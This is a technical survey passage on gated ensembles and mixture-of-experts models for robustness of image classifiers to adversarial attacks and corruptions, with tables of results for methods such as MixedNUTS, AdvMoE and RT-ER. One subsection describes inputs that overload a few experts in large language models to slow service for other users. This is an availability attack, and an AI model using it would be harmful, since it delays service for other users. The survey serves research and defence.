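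To choose the parameters, Bai and colleagues run a modified AutoAttack on $h$ for 1,000 images and record the smallest lead it finds on each image that $h$ still gets right. They then try 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$. For each, they find the threshold that 98.5% of those leads exceed (99% on ImageNet) and set $\alpha$ so that $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ equals it. They choose the combination with the fewest clean mistakes above the threshold. The attack takes about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100, and the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

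Although $\alpha$ is fixed, the system still adapts to the input. Because $g$ puts all its probability on one class, the mixture returns $h$'s answer if $h$'s probability for that answer exceeds its probability for $g$'s class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, and $g$'s answer otherwise. On CIFAR-100, $\alpha$ is 0.986, so the threshold is 0.014. This is hard selection by $h$'s confidence, much like the entropy rule in the certified systems. It also avoids the flaw in returning the most confident model's answer, because $g$'s confidence has no effect.

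Because hard selection can mislead gradient attacks, Bai and colleagues computed gradients on a smooth substitute that uses $g$'s ordinary probabilities and largely bypasses the reshaping of $h$. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 41.80% under this attack and 42.97% when the gradients passed through the full reshaping. Square Attack succeeded on 12 images where the gradient attacks through the full reshaping had failed, but on no additional images when the gradient attacks used the bypass.

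| Dataset and system | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, robust model alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-10, robust model alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ImageNet, robust model alone | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Adaptive smoothing ranked second on CIFAR-100 and third on CIFAR-10 when its paper was submitted, as did MixedNUTS in 2024. Other models have since moved well ahead, at least on CIFAR-10. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is over five percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than MixedNUTS, but less accurate than either mixture on clean images.

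Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS use the same two base models on CIFAR-100, which makes them useful to compare. MixedNUTS is 3.1 points more accurate under attack and 2.1 points less accurate on clean images, which could just reflect a different trade-off between the two. In one ablation, Bai and colleagues chose the MixedNUTS parameters using only 100 images, and the model reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 39.5% under AutoAttack on a test set of 1,000 images. This allows a closer comparison, because the clean accuracy is almost the same as that of adaptive smoothing. MixedNUTS is slightly more robust in this case, although the sampling error is about 1.5 points.

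The trained gate therefore shows no clear advantage over four fitted numbers, even though it adds about 68 million parameters and 9% more computation. The reshaping improves accuracy substantially. On the same 1,000 images, standard MixedNUTS had 82.8% clean accuracy and 41.6% under attack, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% for a fixed mixture without the reshaping. Much of the success of adaptive smoothing's gate may therefore come from information that $h$'s confidence already provides. Adding that gate to MixedNUTS would test this directly. Bai and colleagues expect the combination to do better still but report no results for it.

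## Gates inside a single network

Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS run two complete classifiers on every image. A gate can also work inside one network, where it chooses between alternative versions of a layer while the rest of the network stays shared. People who build such networks usually want to add parameters without adding computation per input, and robustness is a secondary concern.

### From whole models to layers and channels

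A gated layer works like a mixture of classifiers, except that its experts turn the previous layer's features into new features. One network can contain many such layers, each with its own gate. According to *Robust Experts*, Eigen and colleagues put several gated layers into one network in 2013, and Shazeer and colleagues began running only a few experts per input in 2017. If a layer has 32 experts and the gate selects two, the layer has 32 times the parameters of an ordinary one but needs only about twice the computation.

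Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token, so a gate can send different parts of the same image to different experts. In convolutional networks, an expert can be a block of layers, a single layer or a subset of a layer's channels (the feature maps it computes). If each expert has half the channels, the next layer also receives half as many inputs, so the computation per layer falls to about a quarter. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yihua Zhang and colleagues describe a gated ResNet-18 that needs 0.15 billion operations per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.54 billion for the full network.

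Gates in successive layers also affect one another. Ten gated layers with two experts each allow 1,024 routes through the network, and a perturbation that changes the choice in an early layer changes the features that reach every later gate. Some of the earlier guarantees no longer apply. A mixture of classifiers with one weight per expert is right under any choice of weights if every expert is right, but this condition can't be applied to experts inside a network, because only a complete route produces a classification.

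### When more experts can make a network smoother

Puigcerver and colleagues asked whether the extra parameters can make a network more robust. They started from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke about the Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast a model's output can change with its input. A model with $P$ parameters that memorises $N$ examples of $D$ values each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{ND/P}$. More parameters therefore allow a smaller constant but don't guarantee one. This bound depends on the total number of parameters, not on how many each input uses, so a mixture with $E$ times the parameters could in principle be smoother by a factor of $\sqrt E$.

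Puigcerver and colleagues analysed linear experts to find out when this happens, fitting each by least squares to a fixed share of the data. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ is the length of $w$. Suppose the input (1, 0) has the target 1 and the input (0, 1) has the target −1. A single linear model needs $w=(1,-1)$ to fit both, which has length $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. If each input has its own expert, the experts need only $w=(1,0)$ and $w=(0,-1)$, both of length 1. With $E$ inputs at right angles to one another, the single model's constant is $\sqrt E$, while each expert's is still 1.

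The theorem extends this to data that are only roughly at right angles:

$$\|w\|^2\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{E}\max\Big(0,\;\|w_i\|-\epsilon_1\|X^\top y\|-\epsilon_2\sum_{j\ne i}\|X_j^\top y_j\|\Big)^2.$$

Here $w$ is the single model, $w_i$ is expert $i$, $X$ and $y$ hold all the inputs and targets, and $X_j$ and $y_j$ hold those assigned to expert $j$. $\epsilon_1$ measures how poorly a set of perpendicular subspaces fits the experts' shares of the data, and $\epsilon_2$ measures how much the shares overlap in direction. When both are zero, the squared length of the single model is at least the sum of the experts' squared lengths. As they grow, the guaranteed advantage shrinks to zero.

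Specialisation can also make a model less smooth. If the inputs 1 and −1 both have the target 1, least squares gives the single model $w=0$, while two experts that each fit one input have $w=1$ and $w=-1$. The single model is smoother only because it outputs 0 for both inputs and so fits neither.

The theorem assumes fixed routing, so it does not cover an attacker who changes the gate's choice. In the first example, suppose a softmax gate gives the two experts the scores $10x_1$ and $10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two input values. At the point (0.5, 0.5) the weights are equal, but the experts output 0.5 and −0.5. In the steepest direction, the mixture's output changes at a rate of 4.24, three times the single model's 1.41. If both targets had been 1, the experts would agree at that point and the rate would be only 0.71, half that of the single model. A mixture can therefore lose all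 the smoothness it gained from specialisation if the experts with the most weight disagree, the condition described in the section on attacks.

### Vision transformers under attack

Puigcerver and colleagues then tested trained networks on ImageNet, comparing an ordinary vision transformer with a mixture-of-experts version in which every second feed-forward layer had 32 experts, two of which processed each token. The ordinary network misclassified 19.3% of clean images and the mixture 17.8%. The mixture also made fewer errors under a 40-step PGD attack over a wide range of l-infinity budgets, though at small budgets part of the difference was already present on clean images.

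The mixture used somewhat more computation than the ordinary network, at 12.4 billion operations per image compared with 8.9 billion. A larger ordinary network roughly matched the mixture, with and without attacks, but used 17.9 billion. The mixture's benefit is therefore better described as similar robustness with about 30% less computation.

The mixture still outperformed the ordinary network after adversarial fine-tuning at a budget of 8/255, but the fine-tuning raised the error rate on clean images to 51.7% for the ordinary network and 49.8% for the mixture.

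Puigcerver and colleagues compared the experts that the gates chose for each token before and after each attack. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so replacing one of two experts gives an overlap of one third. In the first gated layer, the average overlap fell by up to about 0.2 under PGD and up to about 0.5 under 100 steps of AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The mixture kept its advantage over the ordinary network even under AutoPGD. But neither attack was designed to steer tokens towards weak experts, so the test shows only that incidental changes of expert did little harm.

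Adding experts improved robustness less than one might expect from the factor of $\sqrt E$. On the large private dataset used for pretraining, robustness improved with more experts, up to 16. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all versions with more than two experts were about equally robust to attack.

### AdvMoE: training gates and experts in turn

In convolutional networks, extra experts can reduce robustness if the training method doesn't suit them. Yihua Zhang and colleagues built mixtures with two experts per layer, each using half the channels. After ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a gated ResNet-18 had 45.57% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while an ordinary network the size of a single route through the mixture had 48.12%.

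To find out why, they trained the gates and the experts separately. They began with a network trained only on clean images, froze the experts and adversarially trained the gates. This raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 37.64%. A method that selects one fixed subset of channels for all images reached 20.04%, so adapting the route to each image seems to help. Their figures imply the following breakdown of the test images:

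| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No gate changed its choice | 31.7% | 44.5% |
| At least one gate changed its choice | 5.9% | 17.8% |

The network classified 42% of the images correctly when every gate kept its choice and 25% when any gate changed, so stable gates tend to accompany better predictions. But about 70% of the errors occurred without any change of route, which suggests that the experts are the network's main weakness. Shattered gradients may also have inflated the 37.64% accuracy, since the gates make hard choices and the experts had no adversarial training.

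Next, the researchers adversarially trained the experts as well. This improved overall robustness but made the gates less stable. They concluded that gates adapted to one set of expert weights don't stay robust when those weights change, and that ordinary adversarial training handles this dependence badly.

Their remedy, AdvMoE, makes the dependence explicit. With $\phi$ for the gates' parameters and $\psi$ for the rest of the network, including the experts, the objective is

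$$\min_{\psi}\;L\big(\psi,\phi^*(\psi)\big),\qquad \phi^*(\psi)=\arg\min_{\phi}L(\psi,\phi).$$

The experts should do well when paired with the gates that suit them best. Both levels use the TRADES loss,

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

which combines the error on the clean image with the largest change in prediction that an attack can cause. Solving the inner problem exactly would require retraining the gates after every change to the experts, so AdvMoE alternates single updates instead:

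1. Draw two different batches of training images.
2. Freeze the experts and shared layers. Attack the whole mixture with PGD on one batch, and update the gates.
3. Freeze the gates. Attack the mixture again, with its new gates, on the other batch, and update the experts and shared layers.
4. Repeat with new batches.

This takes about twice the computation of ordinary adversarial training, because each round needs two attacks and two updates.

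Yihua Zhang and colleagues compared AdvMoE with adversarially trained full networks, with small networks the size of one route, and with the same mixture after ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results for ResNet-18 and for a much wider network were as follows:

| Network and method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full | 82.99% | 50.13% | 44.72% | 0.54 |
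| ResNet-18, small | 80.18% | 48.12% | 42.24% | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, mixture, ordinary | 78.84% | 45.57% | 40.42% | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, mixture, AdvMoE | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% | 0.15 |
| Wide network, full | 83.54% | 51.75% | 45.13% | 5.25 |
| Wide network, small | 82.24% | 50.66% | 44.14% | 1.31 |
| Wide network, mixture, ordinary | 77.42% | 46.73% | 41.11% | 1.75 |
| Wide network, mixture, AdvMoE | 84.32% | 55.73% | 45.89% | 1.75 |

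AdvMoE clearly improves on ordinary adversarial training of the same mixture, by almost five points under AutoAttack in both cases. Its advantage over the full networks is much less certain. Its lead falls from 4.0 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack for the wide network, and from 1.7 to 0.4 for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the leads under AutoAttack are only 0.2 and 0.1 points. AdvMoE therefore roughly matches the robustness of a full network while using about a third of the computation.

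Even under PGD, AdvMoE beat the full network in only nine of 12 combinations of network and dataset. One exception was ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the mixture had 43.32% accuracy and the full network had 44.64%. Robustness also often fell below that of the full network when each layer had ten experts or when each expert had only a small share of the channels. Yihua Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of routes, which makes the gates harder to train, and to the limited capacity of each route.

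### Hardening the expert next in line

Xu Zhang and colleagues asked the same question about gates and experts but concluded that a defence should concentrate on the experts. Their experts are complete networks under one hard gate, with four ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and four small vision transformers for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, attacking the experts alone did far more damage than attacking the gate alone. On TinyImageNet, PGD lowered accuracy from 82.05% to 29.21% when it attacked the experts and to 59.00% when it attacked the gate.

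Adversarial training with a hard gate has an obvious gap. On each image, only the selected expert learns, so if an attack later makes the gate switch, the new expert may have had no training on that kind of image. Xu Zhang and colleagues blame such switches for a sudden failure during ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, when clean accuracy dropped by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10 between epochs 80 and 90. Their method, RT-ER, therefore also trains the expert with the second-highest weight:

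$$L=\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{(2)}(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_{(2)}(x)\big).$$

Here $f_{(2)}$ is the expert that ranks second on the attacked image. The first term trains the mixture in the usual way, and the second penalises the runner-up if the attack changes its prediction. Training has to run one more expert per image, but classification costs the same as before. (The paper's appendix writes the penalty as a sum over all experts, which would cost more.)

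The penalty weight $\beta$ needs careful tuning. Raising it from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under PGD from 64.13% to 69.09% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.68% to 77.81%. At $\beta=9$, both fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. An expert can reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same output for every image, so a high $\beta$ pushes an untrained expert toward constant output instead of learning to classify.

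With $\beta=6$, RT-ER's accuracy under PGD was 15 points higher than the 53.74% from ordinary adversarial training. Replacing the gate with a smooth substitute barely changed the result. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 54.36%, so PGD had missed many successful perturbations. That is still about ten points higher than AdvMoE's training procedure achieved on the same mixture in the paper's test.

The TinyImageNet results also cast doubt on the separate attack on the gate. RT-ER had 68.51% clean accuracy but 81.26% accuracy under that attack, and ordinary adversarial training also had higher accuracy under the attack than on clean images. An attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate, so either this one doesn't work against these mixtures or the two figures cover different images. In both cases, the figures are little evidence of how robust the gate is.

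### Pairing a standard and a robust mixture

RT-ER reduces clean accuracy, so Xu Zhang and colleagues combine the robust mixture with a standard one, using the fixed-weight formula from the previous section with weight $\alpha$ on the robust mixture. They also adapt the safe radius of Bai and colleagues, by working out the robust mixture's Lipschitz constant from its parts:

$$L=\sum_i\big(r_i+w_iL_i\big),$$

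where $L_i$ limits how fast expert $i$'s output can change and $r_i$ does the same for its weight. Steadier experts and a steadier gate therefore increase the radius. But a hard gate's weights jump from 0 to 1, so no finite $r_i$ exists for the mixtures in their tests, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

They then train the two mixtures jointly, starting from versions trained separately. Each round first updates the robust mixture with the RT-ER loss on attacked images, then updates both mixtures to reduce the pair's error on clean images. The second update is supposed to increase the robust mixture's leads as well. The following accuracies are for $\alpha=0.7$, with AutoAttack aimed at the pair or at one of its parts:

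| Dataset and training | Clean | Attack on the pair | Attack on the robust mixture | Attack on the standard mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, separate | 89.81% | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 92.29% | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |
| TinyImageNet, separate | 80.74% | 51.27% | 56.25% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, joint | 84.91% | 52.91% | 60.98% | 28.82% |

Joint training improves every figure, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly exceeds the 92.14% of the standard mixture alone. But in every row, the attack on the standard mixture lowers accuracy the most, although an attack on the whole pair could have found the same perturbations. Xu Zhang and colleagues judge single mixtures by their lowest accuracy under any attack. By that measure, the jointly trained pair has 45.55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28.82% on TinyImageNet, well below its accuracy under attacks on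 the whole pair.

The weight helps explain why the standard mixture remains a weak point. At $\alpha=0.7$, the robust mixture needs a lead of 0.43 to outweigh a standard mixture that is completely confident in a wrong answer. Joint training increased the robust mixture's average lead for every class on CIFAR-10, by between 1.25% and 14.42%, but the lead evidently remained below 0.43 for many images.

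### Which part is weaker depends on the test

Yihua Zhang and colleagues' experiments led them to AdvMoE, a training method that treats gates and experts as equally important, while Xu Zhang and colleagues concentrate on experts. Their results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. In both studies, experts trained only on clean images failed even when the gate's choice stayed the same. Yihua Zhang and colleagues found the gates to be a problem later, after they had adversarially trained the experts.

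The designs also differ. AdvMoE has a separate gate for each gated layer, and a change in any of them counts as a failure of the gates. The mixture of Xu Zhang and colleagues makes only one choice, between complete networks that could each classify the image alone, so a switch does no harm if the new expert is also right. Yihua Zhang and colleagues counted changes of route, whereas Xu Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy after a probably weak attack on the gate.

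Newer evidence suggests that the strength of the attack matters most. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an adversarially trained mixture of four networks that recognise human actions in short videos. Its clean accuracy was about 50%. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 42.20% under a standard attack on the gate and 31.98% under a standard attack on the experts, so the experts again looked weaker. Stronger attacks reversed the order, with accuracy falling to 18.13% when they targeted the gate and 28.11% when they targeted the experts. Attacking both together reduced accuracy to 4.95%.

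Wang and colleagues respond by training in three stages. They first harden the gate, then the experts that an attacked gate tends to choose, and finally the whole mixture. In their main comparison, this raised accuracy under the combined attack from 6.15% to 33.96%. The training used attacks closely related to that one, so AutoAttack is a more independent check. Under it, accuracy rose from 21.43% to 34.29%.

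### Single experts that beat the whole mixture

Even when training makes some experts robust, the gate may not choose them. *Robust Experts* replaces one or more blocks of a ResNet with gated layers and trains the networks adversarially on CIFAR-100. A single gated block near the end of the network improved robustness most consistently, and adding a second often did not improve it further. Zhang and Wang instead chose which layers to gate by calculating how strongly the adversarial loss depends on each layer's parameters. In their small vision transformer, the loss depended far more on a few layers than on the rest.

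The balancing loss strongly affected how the gates in *Robust Experts* behaved. A loss that rewards high entropy in the average weights, which is greatest when all experts have equal shares, kept several experts in use. With the widely used switch loss, the gate still collapsed and sent most images to very few experts.

To test the gate's contribution, the researchers switched it off and sent every image through the same expert. With the entropy loss, no single expert did as well as the full mixture on clean images. With the switch loss, the full mixture was usually better on clean images, but under 20-step PGD some single experts beat it in three of the five versions tested. Networks restricted to one of these experts reached about 25% accuracy, up to 7.5 points more than an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18.

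Shattered gradients are unlikely to explain this, because fixing the expert removes the hard gate and should make the network easier to attack. The researchers suggest that collapse concentrated adversarial training on a few experts and made them robust, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the gate sent every attacked image to one robust expert, the mixture would be exactly as robust as that expert, so the gate must send many attacked images elsewhere. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because picking the best of up to 32 experts by their test results favours those that scored well by chance.

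A gate can also choose experts by position in the image. *ReMoE*, a 2026 design for vision transformers, replaces the feed-forward layer with experts for the whole image, its centre and its regions, and uses the network's attention pattern to choose among them for each location. The paper reports substantially better robustness for little extra computation. Its rationale is that adversarial perturbations are usually local. That description fits l1 attacks better than l-infinity attacks, which can change every pixel.

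### Overloaded experts in large language models

Many large language models have layers in which a gate sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many experts. Operators often spread the experts across several devices to fit all the parameters. Load-balancing losses encourage the gates to use the experts evenly during training, but don't enforce this once the model is deployed. Some unusual inputs can make the gates send most tokens to the same few experts, so the devices holding those experts fall behind while the others wait.

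Suppose eight devices each normally process an eighth of the tokens. If one device receives half of them, the layer takes about four times as long, because the next layer can't start until the slowest device has finished. Other users whose requests run on the same devices also wait. This is an attack on availability. The model's answers may be as accurate as before, so a test of robust accuracy would miss the attack.

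Operators can limit the delay by capping the number of tokens per expert, but if the layer skips the excess tokens, the overload can reduce accuracy instead. Puigcerver and colleagues tested for this in their vision transformer, whose experts could ignore tokens beyond their capacity. Their attack increased the balancing loss as well as the classification loss, to make the gates use the experts unevenly. The network made about as many errors as under an attack on the classification loss alone.

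## Noise, blur, weather and other corruptions

Corruptions such as fog and camera shake stay the same whatever weights the gate computes, whereas an attacker can search for a perturbation that sends an image to the wrong expert. A fixed set of corrupted images is therefore a fair test without any adaptive attack. Corruptions also tend to leave visible traces, such as grain, haze or smeared edges, so recognising them is close to an ordinary classification task. The main risk is a corruption absent from training, since none of the experts may then suit the image.

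### Benchmarks and mean corruption error

Most results on image corruptions use the test sets from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness) and four digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

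Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the ImageNet-C score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruptions, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, scores 76.7 after ordinary training.

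A network can get a low mCE just by being accurate on clean images. Suppose AlexNet averages 75% errors on some corruption and a newer network averages 50%, which gives the newer network a corruption error of 67%. If their clean error rates are 43.5% and 20%, the corruption adds 31.5 points to AlexNet's error rate and 30 to the newer network's, so the newer network is only slightly less sensitive to it. A second score, the relative mCE, uses these increases instead of the total errors. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, this score did not improve from AlexNet to ResNet.

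They also advise against training on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure a network's robustness to corruptions it has not seen.

### Experts for high and low frequencies

An ensemble can prepare for unknown corruptions by having each expert specialise in a broad type. Noise and blur mainly affect an image's high frequencies (fine detail and edges), while fog and contrast changes mainly affect its low frequencies (gradual variation across the picture). In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) train one expert for each group.

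The high-frequency expert trains on images with Gaussian noise and blur. An extra loss also smooths the output of its first layer by penalising differences between neighbouring values:

$$L_{\text{TV}}=\sum_{u,v}\Big(\big|a_{u+1,v}-a_{u,v}\big|+\big|a_{u,v+1}-a_{u,v}\big|\Big),$$

where $a_{u,v}$ is the output in row $u$ and column $v$. The penalty makes the expert rely less on fine texture, which noise easily destroys. The low-frequency expert trains on images with altered contrast. The system then averages the two predictions with equal weights on every input, so it has no gate. Saikia and colleagues tried learned ways of merging the predictions but judged the improvement too small to justify the added complexity.

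The comparison covered several pairs of networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all trained with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image. The corruption errors here are plain percentages, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

| Pair of networks | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both also trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
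| One trained on noise and blur, one on contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, with smoothing in the first network | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the additional training images. Dividing them between two specialists lowers the corruption error by only 0.6 points, and smoothing lowers it by another 2.5 points. But specialisation limits how much smoothing raises the clean error. The high-frequency expert alone has a clean error of 16.0%, and pairing it with the other expert lowers this to 11.7%.

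On the full ImageNet-C, the specialists had an mCE of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for an ordinary pair and 53.6 for a single network. This comparison is less strict because the ordinary pair had not trained on the extra noise, blur and contrast. The specialists also did better on photographs of road traffic in real bad weather, with an average error of 14.5% against 16.2% for the ordinary pair. They had a clear gain in snow (10.6% against 13.5%) and almost none in rain.

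Batch normalisation uses averages computed during training. A simpler technique, recomputing these averages from unlabelled corrupted images, lowered the single network's mCE from 53.6 to 45.4. This is better than the two specialists scored without it, although they improved to 41.2 when they used it too. The technique needs a supply of images with the same kind of damage, which a camera in steady rain can provide but a collection of unrelated photographs can't.

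### Weights from estimated uncertainty

Equal weighting gives an expert the same influence however badly a corruption has affected it. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and colleagues, 2021), each expert estimates its own error. The networks predict depth, surface direction or shading for every pixel of an indoor scene. One takes the original image as input, and seven others take processed versions, such as edges only, greyscale or a blurred copy. A change in brightness hardly affects the edges, and noise mostly disappears from the blurred copy, so a corruption that ruins one expert's input may leave another's mostly intact.

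Each network outputs a prediction $\hat z$ and a number $s$, and trains on the loss

$$L=e^{-s}\,|\hat z-z|+s,$$

where $z$ is the correct value. For a fixed prediction, setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $e^{s}=|\hat z-z|$, so $e^{s}$ becomes an estimate of the error. The mixture weights each expert in proportion to $e^{-2s}$, the inverse of its estimated variance. If two experts expect errors of 0.1 and 0.2 at some pixel, they get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula is a fixed rule, but the estimates in it are learned and can differ from pixel to pixel.

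Networks tend to remain confident on damaged images, which would make these weights unreliable. Yeo and colleagues therefore add a second round of training on heavily distorted images. This round trains $e^{s}$ to match the actual error, while an additional loss keeps the predictions from changing. They use Gaussian noise and blur as the distortions and leave both out of the test. The error estimates carried over to 11 other corruptions, on which the weighted mixture had clearly lower errors than equal weighting and matched or beat a neural network trained to merge the predictions.

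The mixture was also somewhat more robust to attacks. Under iterated FGSM with a budget of 8/255, its average error in surface direction was 0.104, compared with 0.134 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.055 for an adversarially trained network. However, the tests did not include an attack designed to make an expert output a badly wrong prediction with low uncertainty, which would give that expert most of the weight.

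For image classification, Yeo and colleagues weighted the ensemble members equally instead of by uncertainty. Eight ResNet-50s with differently processed inputs had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 67.85 on ImageNet-C, against 70.43 for eight ordinary ones, with almost the same clean error. All of the networks had trained only on clean images. Because the weights were equal, the gain comes from the varied inputs.

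### Choosing models by the spectrum of a batch

A gate can also measure the corruption directly. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) builds ensembles called CARD-Decks from compressed networks with 90% or 95% of their connections removed. Half the networks in a deck train with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise. For each batch of 100 test images, a rule selects the half whose training images the batch resembles more. The system runs only those networks and averages their predictions.

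The rule compares power spectra, which record how strongly each frequency is present in an image. It takes the reciprocal of every value, scales the result to length 1, averages over the batch and finds the closest match among 5,000 stored training images of each kind. Taking reciprocals gives more weight to high frequencies, where natural images have little power and noise is easiest to detect. For example, if a clean image has power 100, 10 and 1 at low, medium and high frequencies, and noise adds 1 to each, the clean and noisy spectra are 0.013 apart when scaled to length 1, but 0.081 apart if reciprocals are taken first.

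This is hard routing with a computed rule. It needs no training beyond storing the reference spectra, but it sets the weights per batch, so every image in a batch goes to the same experts. A batch with both foggy and noisy pictures gets a single choice based on their average.

With two networks, choosing one by the input's spectrum was 1 to 2 points more accurate on corrupted images than averaging both, and took about half the computation. The best ensemble of six networks reached 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C and 96.8% on clean images. A single compressed network trained with AugMix reached 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, so the other five networks added 1.5 points.

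Diffenderfer and colleagues also derive a bound on how much robustness the deck can lose between its training images and the corruptions it meets:

$$\sum_{a,c}w_c^a\,W(\mathcal D_c,\mathcal D_a).$$

Here $w_c^a$ is the probability that the gate chooses networks trained on augmentation $a$ for inputs with corruption $c$, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A good gate keeps the sum low by choosing the closest augmentation, but if every augmentation is far from the corruption, the sum is large whichever networks the gate chooses. Diffenderfer and colleagues conclude that a deck with a suitable gate is provably better than a single classifier. However, the theorem compares only bounds on the loss, so a system with a better bound can still be less accurate.

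### Calibrating two models before averaging

Adaptive smoothing used a trained gate to combine an accurate classifier with a robust one. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combine such a pair without a gate, though their robust models withstand changes in the data, not attacks. For each model, they choose a temperature that makes its average confidence equal to its accuracy on validation images from the training distribution. For example, a model that is 88% accurate but 95% confident gets a higher temperature. The ensemble then averages the two models' probabilities with equal weights.

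The tests covered 11 natural shifts, such as satellite data from a new continent, unfamiliar breeds of animal, and photographs in place of sketches. These shifts pose a similar problem to noise and blur, because the new kind of data is absent from training.

| Average accuracy | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

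The ensemble beats both of its members on both kinds of data. Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that when the features the standard model relies on are missing from the new data, its predictions become less confident and the robust model determines the answer. For example, if the standard model gives an image of a deer 0.40 for deer and 0.60 for dog, and the robust model gives 0.90 and 0.10, the average favours deer by 0.65 to 0.35. But if the features now point to the wrong class, the standard model may give deer only 0.02, and the average favours dog by 0.54 to 0.46.

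Three other datasets have shifts of this second kind, such as birds photographed against the wrong background. On these datasets, the reported averages imply accuracy of about 75% for the ensemble and 83% for the robust model alone. The same distinction helps explain why averaging works better against corruptions than against attacks. Blur mostly removes evidence, whereas an attacker creates evidence for the wrong class.

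Kumar and colleagues also tried choosing the ensemble's weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data. Across all 14 datasets, these weights gave 72.1% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble and 73.1% for equal weights without calibration. Familiar images contain little information about which model will be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, and a gate trained only on familiar data has the same problem.

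### Gates that recognise the weather

Newer systems often train the gate to classify the corruption, much as PROTECTOR's gate identifies the type of attack. *RobuMTL* (Shaffee and Reda, 2026) does this for a network that performs four tasks on each image, including outlining objects and estimating surface directions. Its experts for rain, snow, fog, noise, blur and clean images are low-rank adjustments to a shared backbone, like those in RoME. A gate with only 48,742 parameters classifies the image once, before the main network runs. The corruptions are synthetic, so their types are known and the gate can be trained on labelled examples.

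The gate's scores $s_i$ then combine the experts' corrections $\Delta\Theta_i$ instead of their outputs:

$$\tilde\Theta=\Theta+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,\Delta\Theta_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i}.$$

Combining the experts produces one set of parameters, so the main network runs only once however many contribute. Using only the top expert worked best for single corruptions, while mixing all six worked best for combinations such as rain with fog.

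Averaged over the four tasks, the stronger version was 2.8% better on corrupted images than separate networks trained for each task on the same corruptions. A single network without experts was 2.6% worse than those separate networks, and a conventional mixture of experts was 24.0% worse. Shaffee and Reda found that conventional training became unstable with corrupted images, so they trained each expert separately on its own corruption. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separate training and how much from the gate's labels. They also trained and tested on the same types of corruption, so the results only cover types seen in training. The gate would have to represent an unfamiliar corruption, such as a sandstorm, as some combination of its six categories.

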